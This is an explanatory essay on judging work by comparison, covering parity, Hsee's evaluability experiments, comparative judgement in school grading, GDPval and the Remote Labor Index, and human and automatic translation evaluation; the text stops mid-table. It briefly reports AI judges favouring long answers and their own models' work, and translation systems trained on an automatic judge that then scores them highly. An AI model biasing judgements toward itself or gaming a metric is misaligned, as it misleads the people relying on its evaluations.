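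This is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced. Chang gives the example of choosing between careers in law and philosophy, where raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 need not settle the choice. A sceptic can say that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that people just can't tell. Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A person may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste they could be missing.

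Many philosophers have concluded that two things can't be compared if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang thinks that some such pairs can be compared, and are "on a par", which she counts as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and gets slightly worse at each step, in one respect at a time, until it reaches a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. If no such small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, even if neither is more creative and they are not equal. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can use small steps to argue that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

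If a judge always has to pick a winner, two translations on a par will probably win about equally often, just as two equal ones would, so they will get the same score. A small improvement to one of them could distinguish parity from equality. Suppose the corrected version of the lively translation beats the uncorrected one 90 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the uncorrected one and the exact translation have equal scores, the corrected version should also beat the exact one 90 percent of the time. If it wins only about half of those comparisons, the model does not fit.

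Even that would not prove that Chang is right, because Thurstone's full law can explain a similar result without parity. The two lively versions are almost identical, so a judge's impressions of them rise and fall together and a tiny difference stands out. Suppose the correction adds a tenth of a unit of quality, every sigma is 1, and *r* is 0.995 for the two lively versions. The corrected version then beats the uncorrected one 84 percent of the time, but it beats the exact translation only 53 percent of the time if *r* is zero for that pair. On this account, as the sceptic said, the corrected version really is slightly better than the exact one, but the judge's impressions vary too much for the difference to show. An agency that needs only one translation can use either in the meantime.

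### Viewing outputs alone or side by side

People can also reverse a preference when they see two things together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw two dictionaries and others saw only one of them. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
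|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

The difference between the two prices in the "seen alone" column could be chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole almost certainly was not (p < 0.001). Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, whereas everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw one dictionary judged it mainly by its cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries.

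Hsee tested this explanation with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003 percent, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc model ($256 against $212), but those who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). Telling other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent had much the same effect as showing them both players. Students who saw only the 5-disc player then offered more than those who saw only the 20-disc player ($222 against $177).

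People often judge options better side by side than one at a time. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than others valued a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. The larger set is worth more, since the owner can throw the broken pieces away.

But Hsee and colleagues don't think comparing is always better. They describe a shopper choosing between two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one of them ugly but with slightly better sound. In the shop, the shopper can hear the difference and buys the ugly pair. At home, there is nothing to compare the sound with, and the speakers are still ugly. Similarly, an editor comparing two translations of a novel may choose one for small differences in rhythm that someone reading only that translation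 would never notice. If the agency wants the translation that readers will enjoy more, it should probably also show each one to a separate group of readers. If it wants accuracy, what readers notice matters less, as with the dose in the translated leaflet.

### Winning on length

Wu and Aji found that AI judges can favour long answers over better short ones. Huyen also cites a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues in which AI models judged creative writing. When one response was twice as long as the other, the judge almost always preferred the longer one. People also favoured longer responses, but much less strongly. GPT-4 was less prone to the bias than GPT-3.5.

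Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge prefers the longer one 7 times out of 10. The Bradley-Terry model puts the longer answer 0.85 ahead, the same lead that translation B had over C. The preference for length would not show up as a cycle either, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A must be longer than C. A judge who looked only at length could easily produce more consistent comparisons than one trying to weigh accuracy, tone and brevity.

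Thurstone's method was not designed to detect this. *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that no objective test can show whether a single comparison is correct, so a researcher can check the scale only by seeing whether all the observed proportions are consistent with one another. That tests the scale's reliability but not its validity. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied his law to the attitudes of 239 Chicago undergraduates towards twenty nationalities. The predicted and observed proportions differed by only 0.03 on average, which is good evidence that the scale measured the students' preferences, but not evidence that some nationalities are better than others.

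Huyen warns against using preference to settle questions of fact. If a model offers users both "yes" and "no" when asked whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, their votes show which answer they like. Training a model on such votes may teach it to give the popular answer. An anchor would not solve the problem, since a long wrong answer might pass by beating a short, acceptable anchor.

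Researchers can test for a bias towards length by padding copies of some answers with sentences that repeat what is already there, then asking judges to compare each copy with its original. Half the judges should see the copy first, because AI judges often favour the first answer they see and people tend to favour the last. If the padded copies win more than half the time, the judges are rewarding length or something that comes with it, such as an appearance of thoroughness. The same method works for headings, confident wording or a long list of references, but only if someone thinks to test for them.

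## How examiners and professionals grade by comparison

A school can use Thurstone's method to grade essays without giving any of them a mark. In *comparative judgement*, a teacher reads two students' essays, decides which is better, and moves on to another pair. After several teachers have made many such choices, a program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate a score for each essay and ranks the essays by score. A teacher's severity matters much less than in marking, because a strict teacher and a generous one might give the same essay 7 and 11 out of 15 and still agree that it is better than another.

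Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, proposed this as an alternative to marking in 2004. He argued that adding up many small judgements tends to favour reliability at the expense of validity, and that judging the whole is better for some work. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 geography essays from an English exam that students usually take at about 17. The students discussed whether "soft" engineering, such as letting flood plains flood, manages rivers better than "hard" engineering, such as dams.

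The judges were 23 teachers and examiners. They had two official statements of the aims of school geography instead of a mark scheme, and had to say which essay in each pair showed more of "what is deemed important in Geography". The program paired essays at random in the first round. In the next two it paired essays that had won equally often, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From the fourth round it estimated a score for each essay and paired essays with similar scores, which is what makes Pollitt's version "adaptive". A choice between an excellent essay and a terrible one is predictable, so it adds little information. The judges made 3,519 comparisons, about 2 percent of the 158,766 possible pairs, and took a median of 133 seconds over each.

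### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Researchers usually report the reliability of such a ranking with this formula:

reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores ÷ variance of the scores)

The variance measures how spread out the scores are. In the geography study, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81, so the reliability was 1 − 0.81² ÷ 4.96², or 0.97. Pollitt had reported a reliability of 0.96 for 1,000 pieces of writing by children aged 9 to 11. Whitehouse and Pollitt compared the 0.97 with a correlation of 0.59 between markers who had used a mark scheme on a similar geography question.

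That contrast makes marking look worse than it is, because some of comparison's advantage comes from using more people. The 0.59 is the agreement between one marker and another, whereas each essay's place in the ranking came from 12 or 13 comparisons shared among several judges. By a standard formula, the average of five such markers' scores would have a reliability of 5 × 0.59 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.59), or about 0.88.

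Adaptive pairing also inflates the reliability figure. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated the method with random data, where there was no quality to measure, and still got reliabilities above 0.8.

Suppose eight essays are equally good and the judges decide each comparison by tossing a coin. After three Swiss rounds, one essay has won all its comparisons. Its last win was over an essay that was also undefeated until then, so the model counts it as a win over a strong opponent and puts the winner further ahead. An essay that keeps losing to other losing essays falls further behind in the same way. Random pairing would also produce lucky winners, but they would have faced more mixed opponents, so the scores would spread out less. The formula treats the extra spread from Swiss pairing as real differences between the essays.

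Bramley and a colleague later measured the effect on 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that students in England take at 16. The adaptive method gave a reliability of 0.97. They then had judges compare every essay in a smaller set with every other, and used the results to correct the figure to 0.84. Non-adaptive pairs, judged by a separate group, gave 0.72. Yet the non-adaptive scores correlated slightly better with other measures, so the adaptive ranking does not seem to have been more valid. The geography study's 0.97 is probably too high as well, though the GCSE result does not show by how much.

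### What it costs to grade a class of 100

San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) pooled 49 assessments and estimated that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. These figures are another reason to doubt a reliability of 0.97 after 12 or 13 comparisons.

Each comparison involves two essays, so a class of 100 with ten comparisons per essay needs 100 × 10 ÷ 2, or 500 comparisons. The times below assume 133 seconds per comparison, as in the geography study.

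| Reliability | Comparisons per essay | Comparisons in total | Judging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 to 14 | 500 to 700 | 18 to 26 hours |
| 0.90 | 26 to 37 | 1,300 to 1,850 | 48 to 68 hours |

These times may be too low for other schools. The geography essays were at most two pages long, and from the fourth round onward, one essay in each pair was kept for the next comparison, so the judge had only one new essay to read.

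If a teacher needs six minutes to mark such an essay, she can mark the class in ten hours, and having a second teacher mark every essay too brings the total to 20 hours. If their marks correlate at 0.59, the average of the two has a reliability of 0.74. On these rough figures, comparison takes about as much time as double marking and is about as reliable. It may still suit a school with several teachers free, since five of them could share 500 comparisons and finish in under four hours each.

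In a more recent meta-analysis, *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies find that ten comparisons per script are generally enough, but they also recommend raising the target reliability to 0.8. Ten comparisons would often give a reliability below 0.8, according to Verhavert's figures. A school could reasonably start with ten, calculate the reliability of its own ranking, and collect more if it is too low.

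The time needed for comparisons is a much bigger problem for a national exam. The geography exam had about 23,000 entries, and Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 judges would need nearly 15 hours each to rank the answers to one essay question. But at 133 seconds per comparison, that allows only about two comparisons per essay. Giving every essay as many comparisons as in the study would take each judge nearly 90 hours.

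### Whether anyone can say what the ranking measures

Supporters of comparative judgement say that experts in a subject share an understanding of good work, and that the scores reflect this consensus even if nobody has written it down. The method depends on some agreement, because if every geography judge had wanted something different, their choices would not have fitted a single scale. The program can flag judges whose choices repeatedly differ from the model's predictions, and Whitehouse and Pollitt identified four. Slower judges tended to disagree more with the rest, but the slowest did not. That judge, an examiner, took about eight minutes over a typical pair and was also using the study to critique the exam's assessment objectives.

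However, the program can only find judges who disagree with the others. If only one judge notices that a fluent essay is wrong about how flood plains work, her choices will look as erratic as those of someone who has not read the essays properly.

Critics of the method ask what the scores measure. Whitehouse and Pollitt acknowledge that the lack of visible criteria is a flaw of judging work as a whole. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that the method is becoming more popular, including for high-stakes tests, despite relatively little research on its use. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied by summarising findings from a decade of research on its validity and reliability. They published the reply as a blog post because the journal that printed the criticism does not accept responses.

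One test of a ranking's validity is whether it agrees with marks. In an Australian study of 30 stories by children aged 6 to 12, the correlation was 0.92. It was only 0.63 for the geography essays, but their marks were unreliable. If two markers correlate at 0.59, a single marker's marks can't be expected to correlate with any other measure at more than about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. Errors in the ranking would lower that limit further. The judges may therefore have been looking for much the same qualities as those in the mark scheme, though these figures are not proof.

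The judges' comments give a better idea of what they valued. They often used the exam's terms, such as "knowledge" and "understanding", but several also praised the strength or depth of an essay's argument. The words "argue" and "argument" do not appear in the mark scheme. Argument looks like one of Sadler's latent criteria, and a sensible one, since the question asked students to discuss a view. But a student who had prepared from the mark scheme could fairly complain that nobody had told her argument would count.

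She would also find it hard to learn why her essay came 410th. Judges could type a short comment after each choice, such as "argument holds together a bit better", but the organisers discouraged longer comments to avoid slowing the judges down or making them analyse the essay. Whitehouse and Pollitt mention an argument that appeals become redundant once many judges have seen an essay. That might reassure a student who suspects that one examiner was careless, but it would not tell her how to improve. A mark scheme can offer an explanation, though Sadler found that the explanation is not always true.

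England's exam regulator has largely avoided this problem by using comparison in its reviews of exam standards over time. By 2006 it was the favoured method for the part of these reviews in which judges compare scripts from different exams. The regulator can use such a review to find out whether an exam has become easier, and no student needs an explanation of the result. Grading students by comparison would also require anchors, such as last year's scripts with known grades. The geography study did not address how to report its ranking.

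### Professionals comparing AI work with human work

Developers also use comparison to test AI models on professional work, where each judgement takes much longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built with experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

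The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, and its win rate rose by five percentage points after the researchers told it to check its work for such errors and for correctness. A single win rate does not show how much of a model's success comes from the appearance of its work. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

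The researchers scored agreement between two graders of the same work as 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0 if one preferred the model's work and the other the human's, and 0.5 if only one declared a tie. The experts' agreement averaged 71 percent. Two graders choosing at random would average 50 percent if they never declared a tie, and 56 percent if they chose all three verdicts equally often. So the experts did better than chance, but one expert's verdict on a single task is not very dependable. They agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

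OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another, but it did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers, and they still recommend using human experts to grade.

A model can lose a comparison like this because the human's spreadsheet is slightly clearer, even if a client would have accepted the model's.

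### Asking whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents' work is acceptable on 240 projects, mostly real jobs from freelancers, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. To pass, an agent's work has to be at least as good as the professional's.

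The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but these often failed to show whether the work was finished. A design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Instead, evaluators now look at the AI's work as a whole beside the professional's and put it in one of three categories:

1. It does not satisfy the brief as well, or is much worse, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
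2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the conditions for the second category and is also better overall.

The "reasonable client" is meant to keep evaluators' own tastes out of the decision. But the scale has no obvious place for work that is slightly worse than the professional's and still good enough to pay for, so some acceptable work may fail.

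Three evaluators assess each piece, and the majority decides. At the test's release in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5 percent of projects. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when almost everything fails. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of the work at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). However, many failures were easy to spot. More than a third of the AI work was incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

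Models have since improved a great deal. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that the best pass rate, achieved by Claude Fable 5, had reached 16.1 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for the same model. Some of the rise may come from the newer agents' better setup, which included professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

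The center also built an AI judge, which opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the one made by AI. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it passed about as much of the earlier models' work as people had, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
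| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in nearly the right order but passed two to three times as much of the new work as it should have. The threshold suited the mistakes older models made but not those newer models made. In one project, a client wanted a bathroom redesign with a floor plan and realistic pictures of the room. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges are still poor at operating.

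Employers can apply their own standard of acceptance more directly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two scored 65 percent on a rubric in October. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leading models, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. A model that averages 65 percent may not save a manager much time if the manager has to redo the rest.

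Even a model that passed every project in the Remote Labor Index might struggle as a freelancer. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the index's tasks, like GDPval's, are well defined and relatively self-contained. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. Many real clients, like the couple looking for a flat, find out what they want only after seeing the first draft.

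## How translations are judged when many versions are right

Researchers who compare translation systems may have thousands of sentences to score, and for a long time they mostly used programs to do it. The best known is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It compares a translation with a reference translation, usually by a professional, and calculates the proportion of the translation's words that also appear in the reference. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four proportions, reduced if the translation is shorter than the reference.

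Suppose the reference translation of *Elle n'a jamais su dire non* is "She never learned to say no", and a researcher uses BLEU to score two other translations.

| Translation | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never could say no | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| She never learned to say yes | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.76 |

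The good translation scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. The other translation scores 0.76 even though it means the opposite of the original.

BLEU works better than a single-sentence example suggests. Researchers usually pool the matches from a whole set of texts, where any decent system will share some longer sequences of words with the references, and they can supply several references for each sentence. But a system that paraphrases freely will still score lower than an equally good one that happens to use the same words as the reference.

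The reference may also be worse than the translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) studies lines from Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote. In one, a kindergarten director dressed as a wolf introduces himself with a rhymed threat. The approved English reference, "I'm the Big Bad Wolf, and I know a piglet or two!", doesn't rhyme. Claude Opus 5.5, given a short explanation of the line, produced a couplet that rhymes "gruff" with "stuff". The researchers think a professional translator would be glad to have it, but its BLEU score would be lower for most of the words that aren't in the reference.

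They also cite a review of research on literary translation by language models. Seven of the studies it covers reported both overlap scores and the judgements of experts or readers, and the scores broadly agreed with the judgements in only one of the seven.

Newer measures such as COMET are models trained to predict the scores that people would give, and some need no reference translation. They agree with people better than BLEU does, though Zamaraeva and colleagues mention evidence that those without a reference give higher scores to literal renderings of idioms than to idiomatic ones. People still have to read and score translations to train these models.

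### Scores, marked errors, or both

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation that began as a workshop in 2006, runs a contest between translation systems. Its judges have used several methods, and WMT (2026) offers past judgements for training automatic measures. These include rankings from 2008 to 2015, single scores from 2016 to 2022, marked errors from 2020 to 2024, and marked errors with a score from 2025.

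The single scores come from *direct assessment*, in which a judge reads a translation and gives it a number from 0 to 100. This is quick, and organisers can give the work to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. But each judge has to decide alone how many points to deduct for a wrong word, so a strict judge may give 70 to a translation that a lenient judge would give 85. A developer also can't tell from the score whether the system mistranslated a verb or wrote dull prose.

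In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), which Arle Lommel and colleagues proposed about a decade ago, a judge marks each faulty stretch of text and labels the error by category, such as mistranslation or grammar. The judge also rates the error as major, if it significantly changes the meaning, or minor. A program then adds up the points, often 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, and the translation with the lower total is judged better.

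Take a sentence that might open a novel: *Mon oncle tenait une librairie où personne n'entrait, sauf quand il pleuvait.*

| | Translation | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | My uncle was keeping a bookshop in which nobody was entering, excepted when it was raining. | 4 minor | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| B | My uncle ran a library that nobody came into, except when it rained. | 1 major | 1 × 5 = 5 |

In A, a judge might mark "was keeping", "in which", "was entering" and "excepted". The meaning is clear, but no publisher would print the sentence. B reads well but mistranslates *librairie*, which means "bookshop". A wins by a point, though many readers would prefer B and an editor could fix B by changing one word.

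If the penalty for a major error were 3 points, B would win. The two sentences don't show which weight is right, and that may depend on the rest of the book. If the uncle goes bankrupt in the third chapter, for example, the word "library" will confuse readers. A fixed weight also penalizes this mistake by the same 5 points as a wrong dose in a medical leaflet. Sadler objected to adding up merits for similar reasons.

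Another limit of MQM matters most for literature. A translation without errors gets the best possible score, 0, so a brilliant version of the sentence would tie with a merely correct one.

In *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), the judge marks minor and major errors, without categories, and then gives the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. A judge could mark A and B exactly as in the table and still give A 55 and B 75. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect these scores to be more robust than direct assessment, because the judge has just looked closely at the errors. But ESA lets the judge decide how much an error matters in its context, so it brings back some of the disagreement that fixed weights were meant to remove.

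### Changing the judges and changing the view

Marking errors can give a different result from scoring. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators, who could see the whole document, mark errors with MQM in translations that crowd workers had already scored for WMT. The translators' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers', and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

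The two rankings differ in the three ways listed in the title: the translators were experts, they marked errors, and they had more context. Comparing the rankings can't show how much of the change came from marking errors, because a professional will probably notice more than a crowd worker with either method. The comparison does suggest that many cheap scores are a poor substitute for judges who can see what is wrong with a translation.

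*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for professional translators to judge news translations: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking anything. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The table shows how much they agreed about which of two translations was better, on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

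| | Errors marked, one at a time | Errors marked, side by side | Choice only, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was higher when translations were judged side by side, but the only large gain was in German with the errors marked. All the figures are fairly low, perhaps because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

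The side-by-side view made a bigger difference to whether judges treated two systems alike. If two systems both write "library" for *librairie* and a judge marks the error in only one translation, the other system gains five points despite making the same mistake. With the side-by-side view, a measure of how consistently judges marked errors that two translations shared rose from 27 to 68 percent for Chinese to English, and from 45 to 79 percent for English to German.

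Consistency also improved to 47 and 64 percent between translations that had not appeared next to each other. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations refined the judges' idea of what counts as an error. That would be a useful form of criteria drift, since the judges became more even-handed.

Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than ordinary MQM, but it was worse at detecting subtle differences. It may be enough for an agency that only wants to know which of two systems to buy, but a developer who wants to improve a system needs to know where the errors are.

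### Where human translations ranked in 2025

At WMT in November 2025, the organisers collected translations from 60 systems and had people judge the translations for about half of the 30 language pairs. Most judges used ESA, but those for two pairs used MQM. The organisers had chosen many of the texts because a program predicted they would be hard to translate. They also had agencies supply professional translations, which the judges scored along with the machine translations.

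The organisers sorted the results into clusters, so that translations in different clusters differed reliably in quality. Human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs: from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and from Japanese into Chinese. They were in the third cluster for English into Czech and Russian, and in the fourth for English into Serbian. For English into Icelandic, the human translation was alone in the top cluster, 20 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best machine system.

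These results apply to particular translators working under particular conditions. Different sponsors paid different agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain some of the variation. Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which references made with extra expert effort were much better than those made under normal time limits. So the Serbian result does not mean that the best Serbian translators are worse than a machine. Using the translation as an answer key is still a problem, because a system can lose marks wherever its output is better than the translation.

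Automatic scores did not reliably predict the human ranking. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but people ranked it considerably lower. Some teams had used one of the automatic judges to train their systems, which would make its high scores for those systems less informative.

The human scores were not always dependable either. The organisers gave all the judges for each language pair a shared set of texts and correlated their scores. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had three judges, but only 0.28 for Japanese, which had 40. One judge's score for a Japanese passage is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

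### Three translations on one screen

For Japanese, a second evaluation gave a different result. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score nine machine translations and the human translation of 97 English passages from the 2025 contest. The translators marked errors and scored every translation, as in ordinary ESA, but saw between one and four translations on a screen.

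| Translations on screen | Highest machine score | Human translation's score | Human translation's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 5th |
| 2 | 86.2 | 81.2 | joint 4th |
| 3 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 3rd |
| 4 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 3rd |

In the 2025 contest, the same agency's work had been alone in the top cluster for this language pair. The second evaluation used news, videos and social media posts but left out the literary texts, and it had different instructions and judges, so neither result refutes the other. But someone who saw only one of them would think the matter more settled than it is. The human translation came closer to the best machine when judges saw three or four versions together, perhaps because its strengths were easier to see next to the alternatives, though this could also be chance.

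Showing three translations at once cut the average time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, partly because the judge didn't have to read the source again for each translation. It also reduced the average difference between two judges' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. When a judge unknowingly scored the same translation twice, the two scores were about as far apart as before (10.5 points against 9.7). Translations scored lower when shown beside a strong one, as Hsee's experiments would suggest, but only by about half a point on average.

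Clearer instructions reduced disagreement even when judges saw only one translation at a time. In a smaller trial, judges disagreed by 15.9 points under the old ESA instructions and by 13.4 under the new ones. The new scale moves in steps of five, and each band has a description. A text scoring 85 to 100 needs little or no proofreading, while one scoring 25 to 40 needs a major rewrite. These descriptions show whether a translation is good enough to use, which a ranking does not. Clients should read them before relying on the labels, because a translation in the band called "Acceptable" is "usable only after substantial revision".

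For 2026, WMT adopted contrastive ESA, with three translations on the screen. WMT (2026) also planned to have people judge nearly every system, and no longer use automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones first. Some texts came with instructions, for example about formality or how to translate particular terms, and ignoring them counted as an error. Judges therefore have less to guess about, such as whether a greeting should sound formal. The programme, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' findings, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, for late October.

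The references changed too. Many language pairs had no human reference, and for the rest, the organisers encouraged translators to edit a machine's draft. Other references were machine translations that a program had selected. This is cheaper, and after the 2025 results it is hard to argue that an unaided translation is always better. But an editor will usually leave an acceptable phrase alone, so the reference is likely to share more wording with the output of the machine that produced the draft. A measure like BLEU would then favour that machine and others with similar wording. The contest also becomes less useful for comparing machines with people who translate unaided.

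### Literary translation

Literature received the highest scores of any kind of text at WMT in 2025. The best system averaged 98.4 out of 100 for fiction from English into Japanese and 98.6 into Serbian. Kocmi and colleagues were surprised and offered explanations. They had too few stories to select hard ones, and the English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. They also suspected that judges who look for errors may give high scores to a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice.

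Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, found evidence for the second explanation. Students who picked the best and worst of several translations were more likely to prefer published human translations to those of language models than students who marked errors with MQM. Expertise also helped, since professional translators favoured the human versions more consistently than the students did.

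A student marking errors may find nothing wrong with a flat sentence but mark a bold phrase in the human version as unnatural. That would explain the difference, but the comparison is only valid if the human translations were better. It is reasonable to assume this of published books as a group, since an editor has accepted them, but it may not be true of every passage.

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, hired 15 people who read novels for pleasure to judge literary translations. The readers said they read between 12 and 120 books a year. The study used 15 recent novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. For each novel, it used the published English translation and a machine translation of the opening, about 8,000 words or 30 pages. GPT-5.4 translated the text in pieces, then it and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed and revised the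 result in several rounds.

Each reader compared human and machine translations of two books, and each book had two readers. They read one whole version and answered questions about it, then did the same with the other, without knowing which was the machine's. Half started with the human version. At least a day later, they reread the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighted good and poor phrases, and chose the better version of each passage.

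| Question | Chose human | Chose machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version would you go on reading? | 19 | 11 | not offered |
| Which handles dialogue better? | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| Which has more varied or expressive words? | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Which version of this passage is better? | 522 | 250 | not offered |

Readers chose the human version in 63 percent of the judgements on whole excerpts and 68 percent of those on passages. The excerpt result could easily be chance, because it comes from only 30 judgements. The passage result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), even after allowing for the same 15 people making all 772 choices.

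When judging the whole excerpt, the two readers of each book chose the same version for only 6 of the 15 books, slightly fewer than the 7.5 expected by chance. On single passages they agreed 64 percent of the time, and 80 percent when each thought one version was much better. Readers seem able to agree about which paragraphs are clumsy and still disagree about whether the clumsiness spoils the book.

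A publisher would probably care more about the whole excerpt, since customers don't read two translations side by side. When readers rated each version separately, they scored the human translations higher for smoothness and for being acceptable as a published book. They were willing to continue reading 66 percent of the human versions and 54 percent of the machine versions, but that difference could be due to chance. These results fit the word "fine" in the title fairly well.

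Readers' preferences varied widely between books. They chose the machine's version in only 4 percent of the passages for one novel, but in 88 percent for *Hooked: A Novel of Obsession*, where both readers preferred it. The machine translations were also more uneven within a book than the human ones. Readers highlighted at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42 percent of the machine passages, compared with 12 percent of the human passages.

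In Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, for example, the machine wrote that a man's "legs refuse obedience", while the human translator, Bill Johnson, wrote that "your legs won't do what they're told to". One reader understood the machine's version but found Johnson's much easier and more natural. An MQM judge might give the machine's phrase one penalty point for awkwardness, but thirty pages of such phrases could try a reader's patience more than the total score reflects.

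The readers judged the English versions without seeing the originals, so they would probably have missed a fluent mistake like "library" for *librairie*. Their preference is good evidence of how well a version reads, but weak evidence of its accuracy.

The readers could not reliably tell which version was the machine's. After reading both, they guessed correctly in 17 of 30 cases, and 8 of the 20 guesses they were very or extremely confident about were wrong. Some relied on popular beliefs about AI, for example that it uses a lot of dashes or avoids swearing.

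In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have taken quality as a sign of a human translator, or they may have disliked a text because they suspected it was machine-made. Readers guessed the origin of each version before they compared the two, so the order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, loyalty to human translators can't explain the overall result, because the readers guessed wrong too often.

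Ferstler and colleagues then scored the same passages with three automatic measures, and all three favoured the machine.

| Measure | Human | Machine | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
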